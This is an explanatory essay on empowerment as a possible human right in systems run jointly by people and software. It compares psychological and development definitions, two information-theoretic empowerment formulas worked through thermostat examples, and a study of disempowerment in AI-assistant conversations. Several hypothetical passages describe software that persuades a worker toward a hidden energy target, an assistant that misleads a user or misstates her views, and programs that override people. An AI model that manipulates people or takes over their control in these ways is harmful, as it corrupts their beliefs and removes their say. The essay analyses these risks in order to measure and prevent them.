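# Empowerment as a human right: keeping meaningful control as machines become more capable

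## What does it mean to be empowered in a system that people and machines run together?

Empowerment is people's awareness that they have choice and control over the arrangements they live under, and their ability to exercise that choice and control. Psychologists, development economists and designers have written about it since about 1980, mostly as a matter between people. Software complicates this because programs in many workplaces and public services now give advice, draw up schedules, supervise staff and make some decisions themselves, so people live partly under rules that machines help to shape. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober (2025), two engineers at Imperial College London and a political scientist at Stanford, asked in *Self-governing systems* what human rights people could reasonably expect in such systems. They think those rights would relate to five matters, including empowerment.

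### The shared office

An open-plan office is a small but complete example of a system that people and machines run together. In *Socially-Guided Machine Learning for Self-Organised Community Empowerment*, Mertzani and Pitt (2025) imagine the occupants starting with a few fixed rules. Phones stay silent, meetings happen in a meeting room, the air conditioning runs from nine to five, and the thermostat is set to the average of everyone's preferred temperatures, which may suit nobody exactly. As the seasons change, someone proposes a new target every month. Someone else notices that the machine is cooling an empty room, so the group adds a motion sensor. Later they realise that they are hardly ever all in at once, so they adopt a rule that the system follows the preferences of whoever is present.

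Each change is sensible and shifts a little of the decision-making from people to software. Anyone can check the original rule by looking at a clock and the dial, but to check the final one, a worker would have to know whom the sensors counted, what preference the system has on file for each person, and how it combined those preferences.

Pitt, Mertzani and Ober describe a version in which the software also learns from the occupants' behaviour and proposes adjustments to improve comfort or productivity, or to reduce energy use. People then accept, change or reject the proposals. The authors also imagine how this could go wrong. In a data centre, a program that manages tasks would keep as many processors on as possible, while a program that monitors energy would switch as many off as possible. Similarly, an energy monitor in the office may switch off the lights and heating, while the workers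 keep switching them back on so that they can see and stay warm.

The office is a *socio-technical system*, in which people, organisations and technology work together and shape one another. Its *computational components* are the software that makes choices. They range from a thermostat controller to an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. The temperature rule and the silent phones are *social arrangements*, the rules, roles, procedures and norms that members of a group agree to live by and can change. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober use *operational* for decisions that apply these arrangements, such as whether to heat the room this afternoon, and *constitutional* for decisions that settle what the arrangements are and who may change them.

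They also point out that people can break social arrangements, unlike physical laws, and sometimes have to break a rule to show that it needs changing. Software can quietly remove this option. A worker can disobey a notice that says not to touch the thermostat. But if the controller stops responding to the thermostat after six o'clock, she has nothing to disobey, and the group loses one way it could have learned that the rule was bad.

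### Agency, autonomy, control and power

Empowerment is easily confused with several related ideas. One is *agency*, the ability to act in ways that shape one's surroundings. A worker who opens a window has agency. In a limited sense, so does the energy monitor, which is why Pitt and his co-authors call software an agent while denying that it is a person.

Autonomy depends more on whose judgement and values lie behind an act than on whether the person does it unaided. People often confuse the two, and *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on assistive technology, separates them. A person may choose to depend on others and remain autonomous, while someone forced by circumstances to manage alone is independent but not autonomous. On this view, a worker who is glad to leave the heating to software keeps her autonomy, provided that she chose to and can take the decision back. Handing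 over a decision while keeping the authority to reclaim it is *delegation*, and much depends on whether the person keeps that authority over time.

*The Technological Construction of Social Power* (Brey, 2007), a work in the philosophy of technology, distinguishes power *to* bring something about from power *over* a person or thing. It treats power over as a special case of power to, namely the ability to determine what happens to someone or something. Influence is weaker because it affects what others do without determining it, though Brey considers the boundary gradual. For example, a facilities manager who locks the heating at 18 degrees determines the workers' situation. If he also threatens to bill any team that brings in a heater, he is controlling their behaviour. A worker who complains at the next meeting has, at most, influence.

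A person living alone can have the power to set the temperature without having power over anybody, but whoever sets the thermostat in a shared room sets it for everyone. So empowerment in a shared system can't just mean giving each person more control over outcomes, because more control for one person would often mean less for another.

Brey ties empowerment to self-determination, or control over one's own life or future, and sees two ways of getting it. People can gain more power to reach their goals, for example by voting on the heating rule, or they can become better at resisting the power that others exercise, for example with a switch that overrides the energy monitor. Refusal is the extreme form of resistance, and *End-user Empowerment* (Gsenger, Human and Neumann, 2020) argues that an empowered user must be able to decline a technology as well as use it competently. *Designing Collective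 Empowerment to Support Bottom-Up City-Making* (Schouten, Klerks and Cazacu, 2024), which concerns design work with communities, adopts two more terms from earlier research. Power *with* is the ability to achieve something together, and power *within* is people's ability to mobilise their own skills and resources. Five cold workers have more power *with* when they go to the manager as a group than when each goes alone.

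### How the word acquired its meanings

Academic use of the word "empowerment" began largely in community psychology, which studies people in their neighbourhoods and organisations. Rappaport, its main advocate there, was suspicious of professional help that is delivered from a single centre and treated as scarce. In *Terms of Empowerment/Exemplars of Prevention* (1987), he described empowerment as a mechanism by which people, organisations and communities gain mastery over their affairs, and he expected it to look different from one local setting to the next. He included both a psychological sense of personal control and a concern with actual influence, political power and legal rights. Later writers have tended to separate the two, usually keeping only the sense of control.

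The idea spread quickly. In *Empowerment Theory, Research, and Application*, Perkins and Zimmerman (1995) counted 96 articles in the psychological literature from 1974 to 1986 with "empower" in the title or abstract, and 686 journal articles from 1987 to 1993. This success made them fear a "warm and fuzzy, one-size-fits-all" concept. They insisted that empowerment is more than self-esteem or self-efficacy (the belief that one can do something), and that an empowered community is more than a collection of empowered individuals. They also noted that trying to take control can be unwise, as when a teenager confronts the local gang. In Zimmerman's own account, as Gsenger and colleagues summarise it, empowerment has three components: a person believes she can affect things, understands her surroundings well enough to know her resources and options, and acts to influence what happens.

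Work psychologists made the concept narrower and more exact. Kenneth Thomas and Betty Velthouse proposed in 1990 that empowerment is a kind of motivation that depends on whether a worker believes that her task makes a difference, that she can do it well, that it matters to her and that she has a choice in it. Spreitzer (1995), in *Psychological Empowerment in the Workplace*, developed a measure with four corresponding dimensions (impact, competence, meaning and self-determination), which let researchers compare workplaces. But all four are perceptions, and Perkins and Zimmerman observe that they subdivide just one of Zimmerman's components, a person's beliefs about herself. An employer might raise every score with a good speech without giving up any authority. Perkins (2010), in *Empowerment*, still complained that far too many studies examined how to make people feel empowered and too few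 examined how people gain the power to improve their material conditions.

Development studies drew attention to material conditions. The economist Amartya Sen asks what people are able to do and be, whatever their formal freedoms or level of contentment. Naila Kabeer, who works on gender and poverty, reserves "empowerment" for people who gain the ability to make important life choices after having been denied it, and she includes resources in her account alongside agency. Practitioners seem to agree about resources. In *Defining empowerment*, Hennink, Kiiti and colleagues analysed written accounts from 49 development organisations and found resources and opportunity among the mechanisms of empowerment, along with knowledge and agency. Pettit (2012), in *Empowerment and Participation*, adds that the structural side of power is harder to see and address than individual agency. In the office,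 a temporary worker on a weekly contract may be confident and see clearly what is wrong with the heating rule, but still keep quiet until her contract has been renewed.

Elsewhere the word came to mean less. In marketing, according to a collection of definitions in *Assessment of Sustainability Value and Dignified Well-Being in Inclusive Product Lifecycles* (2024), "customer empowerment" means little more than consumers getting better at finding, understanding and sharing information. By that standard, a worker who receives a daily email about the office's energy use is already empowered.

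### Choice and control over the rules

The definition of empowerment in *Self-governing systems* is closer to Rappaport's than to the workplace psychologists'. Under this definition, the members of a group are empowered when they can choose and control the social arrangements they have agreed to follow, and know that they can. Members also hold one another accountable through these arrangements. They need both the ability and the knowledge, because someone who understands the arrangements but can't change them can only watch, even if she is well informed, and she can't use a vote she doesn't know she has.

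Under this definition, empowerment means having choice and control over the rules, whether or not a person likes the results. The authors describe constitutional choice as agreeing on a framework for compromise, rather than everyone getting what they want. So a worker who argued for 22 degrees, lost the vote and is now colder than she would like is still empowered. Her colleague, whose room is always perfect because the software is set to suit him, may not be, if he has no say in how it operates and couldn't get one. His comfort lasts only as long as the software's target matches what he wants, and he can do nothing about it when that changes.

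Pitt, Mertzani and Ober add that members of democratically self-governing groups must be able to abandon a form of governance that no longer fits, and to resist sliding into a worse one. For example, an office that hands all cooling decisions to software during a heatwave should be able to take them back when it ends.

To be empowered in this sense, a person must also be able to think about her own position along five "cognitive dimensions". Mertzani and Pitt describe these as her sense of self-determination and her awareness of her competence in the system, her influence on it, her knowledge of it and its meaning.

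Self-determination means deciding for oneself about the rules. One worker can propose a new heating rule to the group, vote as she sees fit and withdraw if the arrangement stops suiting her. Another gets a message each morning that lets him choose between 19 and 20 degrees, but he has never chosen a rule. Pitt et al. recall that users of early text editors complained of being "moded in" because the program controlled the mode, which limited what they could do.

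Competence here means skill at governing, which has little to do with being good at one's job. A worker who has it can read the energy chart and turn a complaint about draughts into a rule that the system could carry out. An excellent accountant at the next desk may lack it. He has the same vote, but he approves the software's proposals without question because he assumes its judgment must be better than his. Mertzani and Pitt worry about this sort of deference, in which people concede power to a system without meaning to because it seems more intelligent than they are.

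People's influence depends on what happens to their suggestions. Suppose two workers each write proposals. The office discusses one worker's proposals at its monthly meeting and occasionally changes something as a result, while the other worker submits his through a web form that nobody reads.

A worker has knowledge of the system if she knows that the heating software is set to minimise energy use, who gave it that target and where to object. A colleague without that knowledge finds the radiators cold, concludes that the boiler has failed and rings an engineer.

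Meaning is the hardest of the five to define. In the workplace literature, it refers to the fit between what a person does and what she values. A worker who helps make the rules because she cares how people in the office treat each other finds more meaning in taking part than one who clicks "accept" just to dismiss the notification.

Four of these dimensions are recognisably Spreitzer's, with influence replacing impact. The added dimension, knowledge, resembles Zimmerman's component of understanding one's surroundings. It is worth adding when parts of the system learn and pursue targets, because a worker who doesn't know the software's targets has nothing to direct her competence or influence towards.

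The list inherits a problem from workplace psychology, because Mertzani and Pitt describe its dimensions as a subjective measurement. Suppose the office thermostat isn't connected to anything. A worker turns it up, feels a little warmer, and would report a healthy sense of self-determination and influence, but by the definition she has neither the awareness nor the capability. So a high score on all five dimensions, as she experiences them, can't be sufficient for empowerment. Something about her actual situation has to be true as well. Mertzani and Pitt partly supply this with six properties of the group, which they call community health: inclusivity, transparency, diversity, equality, accountability and satisfaction. Transparency, for example, would presumably require telling the worker that the thermostat is disconnected.

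The evidence for the scheme is thin so far. The two authors have tested it on a hundred simulated agents, using a list of keywords to decide how much a new rule raises each dimension, and they say they need a survey of real users to establish the connection between rules and dimensions. The five dimensions are best treated as a sensible checklist of what a person could be missing, and whether anyone can put a defensible number on empowerment is a separate question.

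### From an old political question to a question about rights

Much of what could go wrong in the office could also go wrong without computers. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober list familiar problems of political theory, including how to share things fairly, how to tell whether consent is real, and how to stop a few people from taking control of an organisation and running it for themselves. (In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels called the tendency of organisations to fall under such control the iron law of oligarchy.) They grant that these are old questions in a new setting. Their main claim is that the growing intelligence of the computational components adds to these questions in a way that bears on the rights people should have.

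The argument starts from the premise that when software moves from carrying out instructions to advising, supervising and administering, it occupies positions from which people used to govern one another. In August 2025, this was partly a forecast. As of late 2026, AI agents work alone or in large teams, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Some browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts that their users have connected. An office agent with those abilities could order and install the new heating schedule as easily as propose it.

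According to the authors, two changes then happen together. The software gains agency, in that people come to see it as a partner or an independent actor. And people can lose agency, especially where the software coordinates their work and they think it is cleverer than they are. The authors present this loss as a risk that doesn't follow automatically from the first change. Mertzani, Pitt and two other colleagues had argued earlier, in *The Architecture of Re-Empowerment* (2025), that AI and democratic backsliding have become entangled and together weaken communities' control over their own arrangements.

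The risk is unusual because software can act as an agent without being a person. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober understand democratic bargaining as taking place among people who see each other as in some sense equal sharers in a common enterprise. Such people can appeal to one another's interests and punish a member who cheats. These methods don't work well on an energy monitor, since the threat of expulsion for breaking the agreement means nothing to a program. Worse, the program may be a proxy for people outside the group, a danger that the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of in the 1950s. The workers would then be making concessions to software that cannot compromise and that represents someone outside the negotiation.

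The last step, from here to rights, needs some reconstruction. The paper argues that a group's freedom to change its own rules should operate within guardrails and recognised rights, and that rights, if they mean anything, cannot lapse because circumstances have shifted. The reasoning seems to be that a group that can change any of its rules can also give away its members' say over them. With capable software, it may do so without a vote, one convenient adjustment at a time, much as the office did with its thermostat. A right would limit that process by letting members demand their say back, even if nobody remembers deciding to give it up.

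The authors' claim that the new systems differ from earlier ones in kind, and not merely in degree, looks too strong if it rests on control alone, because a landlord with the only key to the boiler room had power over his tenants' heating long before there were computers. The claim looks better if it rests on who, or what, exercises the control. The tenants could argue with the landlord, shame him or take him to court. Workers facing an energy monitor must first find out who set its target, and the more competent the monitor appears, the less likely they are to ask.

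In most real offices, the employer or the building's owner buys the software and sets the energy target, and a worker who wants to withdraw her consent has to resign. This is a more awkward difficulty because, by the authors' definition, a system that leaves all its decisions to an outside authority is not self-governing, and consent to its rules is legitimate only if people can withdraw it. The account could apply only to places like the eco-villages the authors also discuss, where residents decide together how to share energy and water, or it could set a standard that ordinary workplaces fail to meet. The second reading fits the language of rights better, since people mostly need to claim a right against someone who isn't already honouring it. In the office that would be the employer, and perhaps the software supplier, but a definition of empowerment isn't enough to establish that the employer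 owes it to anyone.

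## How can a person's empowerment be measured?

Workers who complain that new software has taken away their say need a way to show how much they had before and how much they have left. Researchers have proposed two formulas that measure empowerment in bits. Other researchers ask people about their own position, inspect a group's procedures, or judge whether people's beliefs and actions are still their own. These methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same person, mostly because they are based on different ideas of what that person could lose.

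### How much her actions can change

The older formula comes from research on artificial life. In *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for one quantity that any organism could use to judge which situations are good to be in. They thought sugar is valuable to a bacterium, social status to a chimpanzee and money to a person because each keeps options open. To measure those options, they used information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines, and treated a person's actions as the message sent and what she later senses as the message received. They didn't simply count the available actions because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results.

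Let $A$ be her action and $S$ what she senses afterwards. Let $p(a)$ be how often she takes action $a$, $p(s \mid a)$ the probability that she senses $s$ after taking it, and $p(s)$ the overall probability of sensing $s$. The *mutual information* between action and outcome is

$$I(A;S)=\sum_{a,s} p(a)\,p(s\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s\mid a)}{p(s)}$$

This is how much the outcome reveals, on average, about the action. The unit is the bit, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information that any pattern of acting could produce:

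$$\max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

Klyubin and his colleagues called this quantity "empowerment". *Channel-capacity empowerment* is a safer name, because the quantity is much narrower than people's choice and control over the arrangements they live under. The definition also covers sequences of actions, where $S$ is what the person senses at the end of the sequence.

Suppose a worker can set the office to 18, 19, 20 or 21 degrees, and the heating always delivers the temperature she picks. If she picks each equally often, identifying her choice takes two yes-or-no questions, and the room temperature answers both. It therefore gives 2 bits of information about her choice. No other pattern of choosing gives more, so her empowerment is 2 bits.

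Now suppose a controller replaces her choice half the time with one of the four temperatures drawn at random. The draw sometimes lands on the one she wanted, so she gets her choice with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, and each of the other three with probability 0.125. Someone who didn't know her choice would face 2 bits of uncertainty about the temperature, and someone who did would still face about 1.55 bits. Her score is the difference, about 0.45 bits. She still usually gets what she picks, but she has lost over three quarters of her score. The steep drop makes sense if we imagine her using the thermostat to send a colleague coded messages. She would now need more than four times as many adjustments to get the same message through reliably.

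In *Empowerment — An Introduction* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani stress that the measure concerns a person's potential to change her future, whether or not she uses it. They compare it to owning a corkscrew, which most people would rather have than not, even when they have no bottle to open. A worker who never touches the thermostat still has her 2 bits of empowerment. Measuring empowerment also doesn't require knowing what a person wants, which is an advantage when nobody knows or when the people measuring it would like to decide that for her.

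Only effects that the worker can perceive count. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron fire. If you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly, you will never know you have that control, and it adds nothing to your score. This requirement resembles the awareness that *Self-governing systems* requires for empowerment, but it is weaker. The worker has to be able to feel the temperature change, but she doesn't have to know that she is allowed to change it. The maximum covers every way she could act, including ways she has never thought of, so a worker who hasn't been told about the thermostat also has 2 bits.

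A more serious problem is that useless effects count as much as useful ones. If a thermostat is disconnected from the heating but still displays whichever of four numbers a person enters, her control over the display is worth 2 bits, although the room never gets warmer. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that this kind of error has no upper limit. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three moves. The first arrangement blocks all four goals but lets her flip any of seven unrelated switches. At each move she can flip one switch or do nothing, which gives her eight options, or 3 bits per move and 9 bits in all. The second arrangement freezes the switches and lets her reach any one of the goals. It allows only 13 distinguishable histories, since she can reach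 one of four goals at one of three moves or never reach any, and $\log_2 13$ is about 3.70 bits. Channel capacity is therefore higher in the arrangement where she can achieve none of her goals, and adding more switches widens the gap.

### How many goals she could reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from goals instead, inspired by Sen's approach to human welfare. A goal here is any condition the world could satisfy, such as the room being at 20 degrees. For each possible goal $g$, they take the probability $C_g$ that the person would attain it if she were pursuing it, reduced a little for every step of delay. Her *goal-attainment power*, which they call individual power, is

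$$I=\log_2\sum_{g} C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) is greater than 1 and controls how much reliability counts. If we ignore delay, $C_g$ is a probability. With $\zeta = 2$, the worker whose heating always delivers has four goals at probability 1, so her power is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, the same as before. When the controller interferes half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.625² = 1.5625, and her power falls to about 0.64 bits. The sum can be read as the effective number of goals she can attain, which falls from four to about one and a half.

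Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms, conditions that they think any measure of power should meet. The axioms for a single goal require that $C_g$ depend only on how likely the various courses of events are, that it be zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, and that it reach 1 only once she has attained it. Several formulas satisfy the axioms, and the two authors say they chose the simplest for pragmatic reasons.

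The axioms for combining goals constrain the score more. Every goal counts equally, whatever it is about. A better chance at any goal raises the score, and a goal the person has no chance of reaching changes nothing. When two situations give her the same chance at some goal, that goal has no effect on which situation ranks higher. With a continuity condition, these requirements mean the score must depend on a sum with one term per goal. Another axiom requires that shifting probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, so two certain options are worth more than two gambles. Delaying everything equally must also not change which of two situations ranks higher, which leaves only powers of $C_g$ with an exponent above 1. Finally, power over unrelated matters must add up, which requires the logarithm. For example, a worker with 2 bits of power over the temperature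 and 1 bit over a desk lamp must have 3 bits in total.

The axiom that all goals count equally is the easiest to dispute. If the office replaces its four-step thermostat with a forty-step one covering the same range, a worker who can use it perfectly goes from 2 bits to 5.3, though she could hardly feel the difference between neighbouring settings. The freedom to accept or refuse the heating software would add just 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that using a list of goals can lead to distortion and manipulation, partly because some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest, as one alternative, treating every possible state of the world as a goal, but somebody still has to decide how finely to describe the world, so the same problem returns.

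The choice of $\zeta$ matters a great deal too. The worker with the interfering controller has 1.32 bits if $\zeta$ is 1, 0.64 if it is 2, and slightly less than zero if it is 3. Heitzig and Potham favour 2, mainly for reasons of symmetry. With four temperatures, full control then gives 2 bits, a thermostat stuck at one temperature gives 0, and a temperature that varies at random whatever she does gives −2, as if nature had all the power. (Scores can be negative because this example, like theirs, drops their usual requirement that every state of the world fulfils some goal.)

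The symmetry does not show what people lose when control becomes unreliable. Suppose the controller replaces 80 per cent of the worker's choices, so that she gets what she picks with probability 0.4. Her goal-attainment power is then −0.64 bits, lower than if the thermostat were stuck. Channel capacity reverses this ranking, with 0.08 bits for the erratic thermostat and none for the stuck one. Someone who has to decide each morning what to wear might well prefer the stuck thermostat because it is predictable. But predictability is different from control, and the goal-attainment formula combines the two.

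### Why mistakes belong in the measure

Channel capacity is calculated as if a person makes the best possible use of her options. Goal-attainment power depends on a model of how she actually behaves when she wants something, which can include her habits, her errors and her expectations of other people. If the dial is so confusing that she sets the wrong temperature three times in ten, her channel capacity is still 2 bits, but her goal-attainment power is $\log_2(4 \times 0.7^2)$, or about 0.97. The worker who hasn't been told about the thermostat leaves it alone whatever she wants, so by this measure she has no power over the temperature. On this point, the newer measure better reflects the idea that people must know they have a choice.

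It also means that extra options can reduce a person's power. Heitzig and Potham calculate the best number of options for someone who chooses imperfectly. Suppose the worker is nine times as likely to hit the setting she wants as any particular wrong one. With $\zeta = 2$, her score rises from 1.17 bits with four settings to 1.34 with eight, then falls to 1.05 with twenty. Channel capacity keeps rising, from 2 bits to 3 and then 4.3. A confirmation question can help for a similar reason. Suppose a person gives the wrong one of two commands one time in ten, and each step of delay lowers $C_g$ by 1 per cent. Asking her once to confirm raises $C_g$ from about 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, because the extra delay reduces $C_g$ by more than preventing the remaining errors raises it.

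If the dial's wires are crossed so that every label delivers one of the other temperatures, there are still four distinguishable results and the capacity is still 2 bits, but a worker who trusts the labels never gets the temperature she wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a related result about how much the outcome reveals about the goal a person was pursuing. In their simplest case, the person has two goals and attains whichever she pursues 90 per cent of the time. Swapping the two results leaves this information at 0.9 bits but reduces her success rate to zero.

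The table gives both scores, in bits, for a worker with four possible temperatures, with $\zeta = 2$ and no penalty for delay.

| Situation | Channel capacity | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|
| The heating always delivers her choice | 2 | 2 |
| A controller replaces half her choices at random | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| A controller replaces 80% of her choices at random | 0.08 | −0.64 |
| The thermostat is stuck | 0 | 0 |
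| The temperature is random whatever she does | 0 | −2 |
| She sets the wrong temperature three times in ten | 2 | 0.97 |
| Nobody has told her about the thermostat | 2 | 0 |
| Every label delivers a wrong temperature | 2 | No goal attained |

The two measures also differ in less contrived cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random situations, each with eight actions and five outcomes, and compared channel capacity with a quantity that rises and falls with goal-attainment power. The rank correlation was 0.58, so the two measures order roughly one pair of situations in five differently. The set-up favoured agreement, because every outcome was a possible goal and no wires were crossed.

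Modelling the person is risky because, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note, results about the modelled human apply to the real one only as far as the model is accurate. A supplier who assumes that workers are very bad at using thermostats could use the formula to show that removing most of the settings makes the workers more powerful. The workers would need to be able to inspect that assumption and compare it with how they really behave.

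### What people report and how the group works

Mertzani and Pitt combine their five self-assessed dimensions with the six properties of community health into a profile of eleven percentages, which can be more useful than a single number. If an office scores high on competence but low on influence, for example, more training won't help much, and the manager should probably start answering the workers' proposals.

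Mertzani and Pitt's six group properties are only partly objective, although they present them as an objective measure of collective empowerment, in contrast to the subjective five. They explain one of the six, satisfaction, as how well people feel the group has treated them. Their simulation is even less objective because it uses its keyword list to score the group properties too. "Open communication" raises influence, inclusivity and transparency, while "ownership" raises self-determination, meaning, diversity and accountability. The effect then builds up and wears off along a curve they chose because researchers also use it for drugs. An office could improve its transparency score by adopting a rule about open communication, even if everyone ignored it.

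The properties are still useful because, in a real office, most of them would depend on facts an outsider could check. An inspector could find out whether the workers can see the software's energy target, who is accountable for it, and whether the system has everyone's preferences on file. She could then contradict a worker who sincerely says he knows how the heating works.

### Whether her beliefs, judgments and actions are her own

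Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic and two other institutions, needed a definition they could apply to conversations with an AI assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, they call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentic to her values, or her actions don't fit those values. They define values as deep principles that guide a person across many situations, and they think people have to discover these for themselves.

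They illustrate the definition with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland. Or she might know the facts but absorb, under subtle pressure, the view that economic needs should come first. Or she might see the forest clearly and value it, but ask the assistant to draft her public comment because she is short of time, and the draft misstates her position. In this last case she could have written a good comment herself, but she is still disempowered because the definition concerns outcomes, not capacities.

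Many things that look like disempowerment therefore don't count. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation has lost a skill without becoming disempowered. Deferring to another's judgment is not disempowering in itself either. But a person with agency can still be disempowered, since she may act very effectively on values that someone has pressed on her. The definition also sets aside how much the world allows her to do. Sharma and colleagues hold that people, including prisoners, can be empowered within almost any constraints. Suppose a worker's thermostat is stuck at 16 degrees. If she knows exactly why, objects to it and puts on a coat, she is not situationally disempowered, even though her power over the temperature is zero under both formulas.

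The definition is hard to apply because a transcript rarely shows what a person's authentic values are. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly rate only the *potential* for disempowerment, on a scale from none to severe. They compare this to a doctor's control over a patient's access to medicines and much of the patient's understanding of her own health. That control creates a potential for disempowerment, but actual disempowerment depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers her best interest. Severe potential was rare in the 1.5 million conversations they analysed.

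### A contented worker whose every choice is steered

In one hypothetical case, a worker is very happy with her office heating. The software that controls it is set to minimize the energy bill, a target she has never seen. Every morning it recommends 18 degrees with a friendly sentence of explanation, and she accepts. She could pick 19, 20 or 21 and the heating would deliver it, but she never does, because the software has learned which sentences persuade her.

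Her channel capacity is 2 bits, exactly as it would be if nobody were influencing her.

Her goal-attainment power depends on how the software steers her. If it has changed what she wants, she still has 2 bits, because she would get any of the four temperatures if she wanted it. But suppose that on days when she arrives wanting something warmer than 18 degrees, the software talks her out of it seven times in ten. Then she attains 18 degrees for certain and each of the others with probability 0.3. The sum is 1 + 3 × 0.3² = 1.27, so her power is about 0.34 bits. The measure therefore detects steering that defeats her goals but misses steering that replaces them, which is worrying because a more persuasive program would be better at replacing them.

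If a contented worker fills in a questionnaire on Mertzani and Pitt's five dimensions, she will probably give herself high marks, even for knowledge, because she doesn't know what she hasn't been told. Her satisfaction score will also be high. Transparency and accountability should get low scores, but only if someone other than the workers rates them.

The definition in *Who's in Charge?* is especially useful here because it doesn't depend on whether she is content. If the software tells her that her colleagues are comfortable at 18 degrees when they are freezing, she has a false belief, and if she cares about them, her action doesn't fit her values. But if everything the software tells her is true and 18 degrees does suit her values, she is not situationally disempowered, however thoroughly the software steers her. She may still be disempowered by the definition in *Self-governing systems*,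 because she has no say over the target behind the recommendations.

The formulas can capture this if the list of outcomes includes rules as well as temperatures. Suppose the two possible goals are keeping the software's present target and replacing it with the workers' comfort. If she has no way to change the target, the first goal is certain and the second impossible, so she has 0 bits of empowerment over the rule, even though she has full power over the temperature. Reporting the two scores separately matters because in a combined score, a finer thermostat could easily offset the loss of any say over the target.

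However, both formulas undervalue voting. Suppose the office lets its five workers decide the target by majority, and each of the other four is equally likely to vote either way. Her preferred option wins if at least two of them agree with her, which happens with probability 11/16. With $\zeta = 2$, her goal-attainment power over the rule is $\log_2(2 \times (11/16)^2)$, or about −0.08 bits, which is slightly worse than having no vote on a target that nobody can change. Channel capacity gives her vote only about 0.10 bits. This is because a fair vote makes the result uncertain for each voter, and both measures count uncertainty as a loss of power, whether it comes from a faulty controller or from colleagues with an equal say.

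Heitzig and Potham mention that one could also define the power of a group over its shared goals. The five workers together can choose either target for certain, so they have 1 bit as a group. But they would have the same 1 bit if one of them always decided and the other four went along, so an assessor would still have to find out who takes part in the decision and whether their votes count equally.

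## Could empowerment be a human right?

An empowerment score can show that workers have lost their say over the office heating, but not that anyone has wronged them, because people often lose control over things they had no right to control. If empowerment were a human right, someone would have a duty to give the workers that say and would need a very good reason to take it away.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights* entry gives four features of human rights. They are rights, so most of them place duties on somebody. They come in lists, and each covers something fairly specific. Everyone has them, whatever the local law provides. They have high priority, although other considerations can sometimes override most of them. A moral right can exist before any treaty mentions it, and a treaty can create a legal right that few people would think important enough to be a human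 right, such as the entry's example of free admission to national parks. So whether empowerment could be a human right depends mainly on the reasons for it, rather than on how much of it the law already protects.

### Rights that already go by this name

The phrase "empowerment rights" has been in use since the 1980s. In *Assessing National Human Rights Performance*, Donnelly and Howard-Hassmann (1988) chose ten rights for judging a state's record, because the main UN documents contain too many to measure. They sorted the ten into four groups. Survival rights cover life, food and health care, and membership rights cover family life and freedom from discrimination. Protection rights cover an independent judiciary and habeas corpus, which lets prisoners challenge their detention in court. Empowerment rights cover education, a free press and freedom of association. In their view, these give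 people control over their own lives and over the state.

They included this last group because courts offer limited protection against abusive laws. Soviet judges followed the law when they convicted dissidents, but the laws themselves were abusive. When South African courts overturned emergency legislation in 1986, the government redrafted it without the technical errors. A right to have the rules applied correctly was little help to people in these countries, who needed to "set the rules of the game". *Self-governing systems* calls decisions about the rules themselves constitutional. A worker has a much milder version of the same problem when her heating software correctly applies a target she objects to.

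Later projects used the same name for different sets of rights. The CIRI Human Rights Data Project, led by David Cingranelli and David Richards, scored governments on seven rights: foreign travel, movement within the country, speech, assembly and association, religion, workers' rights and free elections. It summed these scores into an empowerment index from 0 to 14 that left out education. The Human Rights Measurement Initiative's *Rights Intelligence Dataset* (2024) grades about 190 countries on "empowerment rights", meaning freedoms that let people be who they are and take part in society without fear of reprisal. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General Comment No. 13* (1999) calls education an empowerment right because marginalised people can use it to lift themselves out of poverty and participate fully in their communities.

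None of these amounts to a right to empowerment itself. "Empowerment" here is a label for familiar rights, or for what those rights do for people, and people hold these rights mainly against governments. So a country could get the top score on the CIRI index while most of its workforce was managed by software whose rules they had never seen.

### What the right could be

The broadest candidate comes from the definition in *Self-governing systems*. As a right, it would entitle people to join the other members of their group in choosing and controlling the social arrangements they live under, and to know that they can.

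Pitt, Mertzani and Ober raise the possibility of this right but barely argue for it. After defining empowerment, they discuss whether one person, a few or many should rule. They don't explain why members are entitled to empowerment, how much they are entitled to, or who owes it to them. They come closest to an argument in a later passage on human flourishing, where they follow Aristotle in thinking that people live well by exercising judgment, sociability and communication in a community that governs itself cooperatively. If so, someone shut out of governing misses part of a good life. But something can be part of a good life without being a right, as friendship is. They also write of a "right to human rights", which seems to mean that rights should be built into these systems by their designers as well as protected in law. Their examples, a right to a human decision and a right to an explanation,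 are much narrower than control over the rules.

Mosayebi (2022), in *Juridical Empowerment*, defends a narrow moral right of people in extreme poverty to be enabled to assert their other human rights. He starts from Kant's idea of "rightful honour", a duty to assert one's own worth as a human being in relation to others. People in extreme poverty often don't know their rights, don't value them, or have nowhere to claim them effectively. Others therefore have a duty to help them become able to make claims for themselves, whether through lawsuits, demonstrations or organising. Mosayebi accepts that a hungry person may need food first, but he objects to aid that is never meant to do more, because it treats the recipient as someone who lives by the favour of others.

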